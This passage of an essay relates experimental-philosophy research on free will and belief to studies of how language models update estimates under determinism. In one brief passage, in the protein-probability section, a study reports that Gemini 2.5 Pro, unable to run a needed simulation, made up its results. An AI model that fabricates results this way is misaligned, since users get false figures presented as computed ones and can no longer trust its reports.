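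For actions, the difference seems to be reversed. Inside Science's *Everyone Thinks Everyone Else Has Less Free Will* describes research by the psychologist Emily Pronin, who found that people generally think they have more free will than others do. She attributes this to people judging others by what they see and themselves by what they think and feel. The same habit could explain both results. A woman wondering whether to change jobs is aware of her options and feels free, but when she wonders whether to stop believing in climate change, she is aware of the temperature records and feels she has no choice.

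### Which judgement is better informed

People know more about their own evidence than about anyone else's. A doctor who has just read a positive strep test can tell how convincing it is, while a stranger who hears only that she "believes it is strep" can easily imagine her believing something else. This is a good reason to trust what people say about whether they could drop a belief of their own while looking at the evidence for it. It also suggests that the ratings for Mrs Platters and Malcolm were generous partly because the raters were not in their situation.

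But introspection can miss things. A man who feels that the facts leave him no choice may have spent ten years avoiding newspapers that disagree with him. If his sister has noticed, she would be right that he had some control over his belief, though only indirect control. People who introspect also tend to think of beliefs they hold firmly. Cusimano told Dolan that he thought the feeling of low control was probably closer to the truth, but that psychologists had not fully established this.

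Later work suggests that people's view of others is less extravagant than "anyone can choose to believe anything". Cusimano, Zorrilla and colleagues, in *Psychological Freedom, Rationality, and the Naive Theory of Reasoning* (2024), asked how hard it would be for someone to reach a belief by a particular route. One character, a ship's captain called Jeremiah, believes that he is heading into a severe storm and wishes that he didn't, because the belief makes him anxious. He then hears a weather station forecast clear skies. Some participants learned that the station was reliable, and others that it was not. They rated how easily he could come to believe that there would be no storm, from 1 (extremely difficult) to 7 (extremely easy). Other participants read similar stories about a student's grade, a police officer's assignment and the benefits of exercise. The averages for all four stories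 were as follows:

| What the character does | Strong evidence for the wished-for belief | Weak evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks about the evidence | 4.25 | 3.40 |
| Forgets or ignores the new information | 2.63 | 3.20 |

Although the characters all wanted the belief equally, participants thought that reasoning would help much more when the evidence was good, and that a character who ignored good evidence would lose this advantage. This suggests that participants did not think wanting a belief was enough to acquire it. Cusimano and colleagues conclude that people think a person can start the process of reasoning and influence it by controlling what goes into it, but cannot overrule it. John Locke made a similar point when he wrote that a person can choose whether to look at a field in winter, but not what they see there.

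The experiment shows that people who say a character can "choose to believe" also expect belief to follow the evidence when they have to think about how the change would happen. These views are consistent if "choosing" includes choosing what to think about. The experiment did not test whether Jeremiah could skip the reasoning and just decide.

### Whether determinism would make beliefs idle

Surveys about determinism are informative only if participants understand it. In 2007 Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe described a "Universe A" in which earlier events completely cause everything that happens, including human decisions. More than four in five participants said nobody in it could be fully morally responsible. But when the question was about Bill, who lives in Universe A and kills his wife and children, 72 per cent said he was fully responsible.

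In *Experimental Philosophy on Free Will* (2011), Eddy Nahmias and Dylan Murray proposed that many of the people who denied responsibility had mistaken determinism for "bypassing", in which a person's thoughts play no part in what they do. They asked participants about free will and responsibility in a deterministic universe, and whether people's decisions, desires and beliefs there affect what they do. According to *Explaining Away Incompatibilist Intuitions* (2012), most people who thought determinism ruled out free will also thought it involved bypassing. Of those who understood determinism correctly, the vast majority thought it was compatible with free will.

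Bypassing is similar to fatalism, and determinism implies neither. If bypassing were true, the doctor's belief that her patient has strep throat would make no difference to what she prescribed, so there would be little point in getting the diagnosis right. People who think determinism involves bypassing will naturally feel that it makes weighing evidence a pretense.

David Rose and Shaun Nichols replied that Nahmias and Murray might have reversed cause and effect. Perhaps people first judge that nobody in a deterministic universe has free will, and then infer that decisions there have no effect. Someone who thinks a real decision must be undetermined could reason that Universe A contains no real decisions, so decisions can have no effect there.

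The two explanations make different predictions. If the confusion causes the verdict, then among people who see equally much bypassing, the verdict on free will should not depend on whether the universe they read about was deterministic. If the verdict causes the confusion, then among people with the same verdict, the amount of bypassing they see should not depend on which universe they read about. Rose and Nichols compared statistical models of both kinds and found that the second fitted better. This is useful evidence, but such models assume that nothing else causes both answers. A participant who skims the story and takes "completely caused" to mean "helpless" might give both answers without inferring either from the other. Rose and Nichols's explanation also works better for decisions than for beliefs, since few people think a real belief has to be undetermined.

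Gunnar Björnsson and Derk Pereboom questioned whether participants were confused. A person who says that decisions have "no effect" in Universe A may mean that they add nothing to what earlier causes had already settled, which is true if determinism is true. Björnsson tested this by asking more directly whether earlier events lead to actions *through* what people believe and want. His results suggested that people who deny responsibility in such universes generally accept that earlier events work this way. He suggests that they deny responsibility because thinking about distant causes draws attention away from the person's own motives, which then seem a less satisfying explanation of the action.

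Some of the answers are hard to attribute to the wording of the questions. *Do People Think That Free Will Is Incompatible with Determinism?* (2025), a post on the Experimental Philosophy Blog, discusses people's reluctance to accept that someone in a deterministic universe could crave ice cream but resist buying any. It argues that researchers should stop blaming such answers on their materials, because people may think that determinism rules out ordinary self-control. If they do, they are wrong about determinism, because earlier causes can produce a person who resists ice cream as easily as one who gives in.

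Misunderstanding determinism can also lead people to give compatibilist answers. *A Naturalistic Vision of Free Will* reports that roughly four in five people who read about a technology that could predict every decision from brain activity said it would not rule out free will. But some of them may have assumed that the person could still surprise the machine, in which case they were not imagining a deterministic world. *Intuitions about Free Will and the Failure to Comprehend Determinism* reports two studies that looked for this mistake, as well as for bypassing and fatalism, and calls the results alarming. Counting compatibilist answers therefore shows little unless researchers also check how each participant understood determinism.

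Even the bypassing questions do not fully cover the case of the doctor and her test strip, because they are about whether beliefs affect what people do. A participant could answer them correctly and still think that evidence has no effect on what people believe. To study belief revision, researchers would have to ask whether a doctor in Universe A who saw a positive strip would have reached the same diagnosis if the strip had been negative. Participants who say yes have confused determinism with fatalism. Those who say no, but still deny that she weighed the evidence, may understand determinism and think that weighing evidence requires being able, in the strict sense, to conclude otherwise.

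## Computer programs that revise their estimates

A program that learns the value of a symbol from wins and losses can be only a few lines long. Suppose its estimate starts at 0 and moves a fifth of the way toward each outcome, with a win worth 1 and a loss worth −1. After two wins and then a loss, the estimate is 0.088 every time the program runs. If the third outcome is a win instead, the estimate is 0.488. The program cannot do otherwise in the strict sense, since the same inputs always produce the same number, but its estimate still depends on the evidence.

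Experiments on people cannot show whether a determined learner could do this, because nobody knows whether people are determined. A program with fixed inputs and no random element is determined at every step, so anything it learns, it learns under determinism. (A computer is a physical object, and if physics involves chance, a stray particle could change a digit in its memory. But engineers design computers so that this almost never affects a result, and programs don't learn by means of such accidents.)

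A few lines of arithmetic are very different from a doctor's reasoning. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, are more similar to it because they can read a description of a patient, estimate a risk and change the estimate when they receive new results. But they normally include a random element.

### Taking the randomness out

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains that the model computes a score for every token that could come next and converts the scores into probabilities. The program then picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the pick. In the paper's example with four tokens, the token with the highest score has a 45 per cent chance of being picked at a temperature of 2, 64 per cent at 1 and 87 per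 cent at 0.5. At zero, the program always picks that token.

Even at higher temperatures, the "random" numbers used to pick tokens usually come from ordinary arithmetic, as did the numbers that assigned patients in the toy medical trial. If the arithmetic starts from the same number and everything else is the same, the program picks the same tokens.

In practice, a temperature of zero does not guarantee the same answer twice. *The Unseen Variable* describes a test in which a model from Alibaba's Qwen family answered one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and gave 80 different answers. Thinking Machines Lab, which ran the test, explains why in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding.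 If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A server handles many people's requests together, and the number of requests affects the order of its additions. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then differs too.

So the answers vary because the server handles different sets of requests. Given the same set, it produces the same output. Once Thinking Machines Lab made the order of addition independent of the number of requests, all 1,000 answers were identical. This made the model much slower, but LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a version that cut the average slowdown from 61.5 to about 34 per cent. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the same approach has made one kind of training fully reproducible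 too. Training changes the model itself, so what the model learns this way lasts longer than what it learns from a prompt.

### Slot machines described in words

Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues tested Claude 1.3, an early Anthropic model, at temperature zero in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters* (2024). Their prompt described four casinos with two slot machines each. Each machine paid 50 cents either a quarter or three quarters of the time, and otherwise paid nothing. The model had 96 visits to win as much as it could. After each visit, the researchers added the result to a list in the prompt and asked for the next pick. The model itself did not change, so it could learn about the machines only from the list.

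The program learned to pick better machines. Over 50 runs, the amount it missed by picking worse ones fell by almost half between the first visit to a casino and the last. Schubert and colleagues then fitted a learning rule that psychologists use for people. The learning rate was 0.87 for outcomes better than expected and 0.10 for outcomes worse than expected. People also learn more from outcomes that are better than expected, but their bias is weaker.

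In a separate task, the list mixed the model's own picks with visits on which "someone else" had played. The model's learning rates for its own picks were 0.35 for good outcomes and 0.08 for bad ones, but a single rate for both best explained how it learned from the other player's outcomes. Those outcomes also helped it pick better machines. Valérian Chambon's group had found the same pattern in people when comparing options they chose with options imposed on them.

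The human pattern is not evidence that people's choices are undetermined, although a free choice might seem to contribute something that an imposed one lacks. The same pattern appeared in a program whose own picks were no freer from causes than the other player's. The only relevant difference was whether the prompt read "you played" or "someone else played".

The learning rates are less certain. As in the human experiments, a habit of repeating earlier picks might look like a bias, and Schubert and colleagues accept that some other process could explain their results. The model might also have learned the pattern from human text, but the researchers found it again in small networks they had trained only on slot-machine games. They suggest that the bias may be a rational way to play. Godara's simulations leave open the possibility that the analysis produced the apparent bias, since networks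 trained this way come close to ideal learners, and the standard analysis can show a bias in ideal learners that have none. Either way, Claude used the list to find out which machines paid better.

### Sticking to an earlier answer

Later experiments gave models an answer to defend. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, mainly tested Google's Gemma 3 12B. They asked it to choose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 and 25.3 degrees for Ban Pa Sak. They then passed on advice, supposedly from another model of known accuracy, and asked for a final answer. Sometimes the prompt still showed the first answer, and sometimes the researchers had replaced it with "xx". In a further experiment, they told the model that the first answer had come from a different model. It changed the first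 answer this often:

| Whose answer the prompt said it was | First answer shown | First answer hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 13.1% | 32.5% |
| Another model's | 33.2% | 31.3% |

Seeing the first answer made the model stick to it only when the prompt presented the answer as the model's own. In an easier task, choosing which of two numbers was even, the researchers sometimes replaced the model's first answer with the wrong one. The model corrected it about three quarters of the time, so it was not simply copying.

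The model also overreacted to disagreement. If it is 80 per cent confident in an answer and an adviser who is right 70 per cent of the time disagrees, its confidence should fall to about 63 per cent under Bayes's theorem. With the first answer hidden, opposing advice moved the model's confidence about 2.6 times as far as it should have. In this example, that would lower its confidence to about 37 per cent and reverse the answer. Supporting advice had almost exactly the right effect.

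Kumaran and colleagues used a temperature of 1, so chance affected which answers the model gave. But they calculated its confidence from the scores it computes before any random pick.

### Newer models and harder tasks

Studies from 2026 suggest that how well a model revises its estimates depends heavily on the task and on whether the model can write out intermediate steps before it answers. Many newer models can do this, and their makers call it reasoning.

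Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, invented proteins and gave models the exact probabilities linking each protein to possible laboratory results. In one example, four proteins were equally likely before a measurement, and the most likely one should have had a probability of 0.967 afterwards. Gemma 4 31B gave 0.643 when it had to answer at once and exactly 0.967 when it could reason first. In a larger test with eight proteins and up to six experiments, reasoning models stayed close to the correct probabilities throughout, and their remaining errors were mostly arithmetic mistakes.

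A harder version had no exact formula for the answer. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified that it needed a simulation but could not run one, so it made up the results. It gave one protein a probability of 0.85, when the correct figure was 0.26. When it could run code, it wrote a working simulation that gave 0.27. The simulation drew a million random samples for each protein, but the program set the random number generator's starting number to 0, so even these samples would be the same on every run.

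Models did much worse when they had to withdraw a conclusion. In *DERELAB*, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) gave nine models general rules with exceptions, then added facts one at a time. In everyday terms, a model might conclude that Pip can fly because Pip is a bird, then learn that Pip is a penguin. The tests used made-up words so that models could not rely on remembered facts. In 17 of 19 combinations of model and task, models were reliably better at handling facts that supported their current answer than facts that undermined it. On one kind of task, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 responded correctly to about 97 per cent of supporting facts but only 3.5 per cent of undermining ones. For Qwen3-32B, the gap was 67 percentage points without reasoning and 1 point with it.

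Reasoning did not always help. GPT-5-mini, which also reasons before answering, had a gap of 67 points on the same task. It correctly described 95 per cent of the undermining facts as weakening its conclusion, but gave the right new answer only 20 per cent of the time. In Fischer and Ravizza's terms, it looks receptive to evidence without reacting to it, like the doctor who says a trial has convinced him but carries on as before. But the recognition may be shallow, because most of the other models the researchers retested labelled such facts much less accurately when the two questions came in the opposite order.

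In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, Zeng and Zhang (2026) had models use the records of 2,000 intensive-care patients to estimate the risk that a patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours. They then altered the breathing measurements given to one small model, Qwen3-8B. Strong signs of deterioration raised its estimate by 45 percentage points on average, while equally strong signs of improvement lowered it by 26. An estimate of 30 per cent has more room to rise than to fall, but adjusting for this did not remove the imbalance for moderate or strong evidence. Irrelevant information left the estimate unchanged.

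Zeng and Zhang also kept the patient's measurements the same and changed only the earlier estimate they gave the model. Raising it from 10 to 90 per cent raised the new estimate by 26 points. That isn't necessarily a mistake, since conditionalization also starts from an earlier credence. But when the model received its own real earlier estimates, its error grew in 46 per cent of cases and shrank in 30 per cent. Its forecasts were also poor to begin with. Given one patient who would soon need a ventilator and one who would not, it assigned the first a higher risk only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

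These studies tested models smaller or older than the best available in late 2026, so the error rates may not apply to the best ones. Gemma did better on the protein problem when it could take more steps, and Gemini when it could run code. Neither change made the models less subject to causes, so the errors don't suggest that determinism prevents good revision.

### Whether programs believe anything

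A critic can reply that none of these programs revised a belief. On this view, a language model turns one set of numbers into another without taking anything to be true or recognising anything as a reason, so it is only a more complicated thermometer. Zeng and Zhang themselves use "belief" to mean the risk estimate a model expresses, and say they don't mean to imply human-like mental states.

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, studied the internal activity of models as they played games with hidden information, including a form of poker. They trained simple statistical tools to infer facts such as an opponent's card from this activity. These inferences were usually more accurate than the answers the model gave when asked. The researchers call them "internal beliefs", but note that they need not be beliefs in the philosophical sense. Tree rings,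 for example, carry information about past summers without the tree believing anything. Beliefs also normally guide what people do, but when the researchers altered the models' internal activity, their moves changed only weakly.

Filbry and colleagues report another result that helps the critic. Suppose a model gives one team a 60 per cent chance of winning a match and the only other possible winner a 50 per cent chance. Someone who bet on both teams at those odds would pay $1.10 for a certain return of $1. When the researchers asked about related events in separate conversations, the models usually made errors of this general kind in more than half of cases. Within a single conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro made them in one case in ten and Gemma 4 31B in one in thirty. People usually carry their opinions from one conversation to the next, so it is reasonable to doubt that these models have settled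 opinions.

But even if the critic is right, the programs fall short because they lack understanding or a lasting point of view, not because their outputs have causes. Raising the temperature makes a model's answers more random, but it would be strange to think that this brings the model closer to believing them. It would make no difference if the random numbers came from a truly undetermined physical process instead of arithmetic.

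A libertarian can answer that free will is not randomness, and that a thinker must decide for herself what to conclude. Perhaps understanding a reason requires this kind of control, but that would need a separate argument. The fact that today's programs don't understand reasons doesn't show it, because the cause may be something else, such as having no body, no experiences or no memory between conversations.

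The critic has a stronger case for refusing to draw conclusions about people from programs. An aeroplane shows that flying doesn't require flapping wings, but birds still flap theirs. Likewise, a program can show that a determined system can track evidence, but human thought might still involve undetermined events, or a grasp of reasons that no program has, and finding out whether it does would require studying people.
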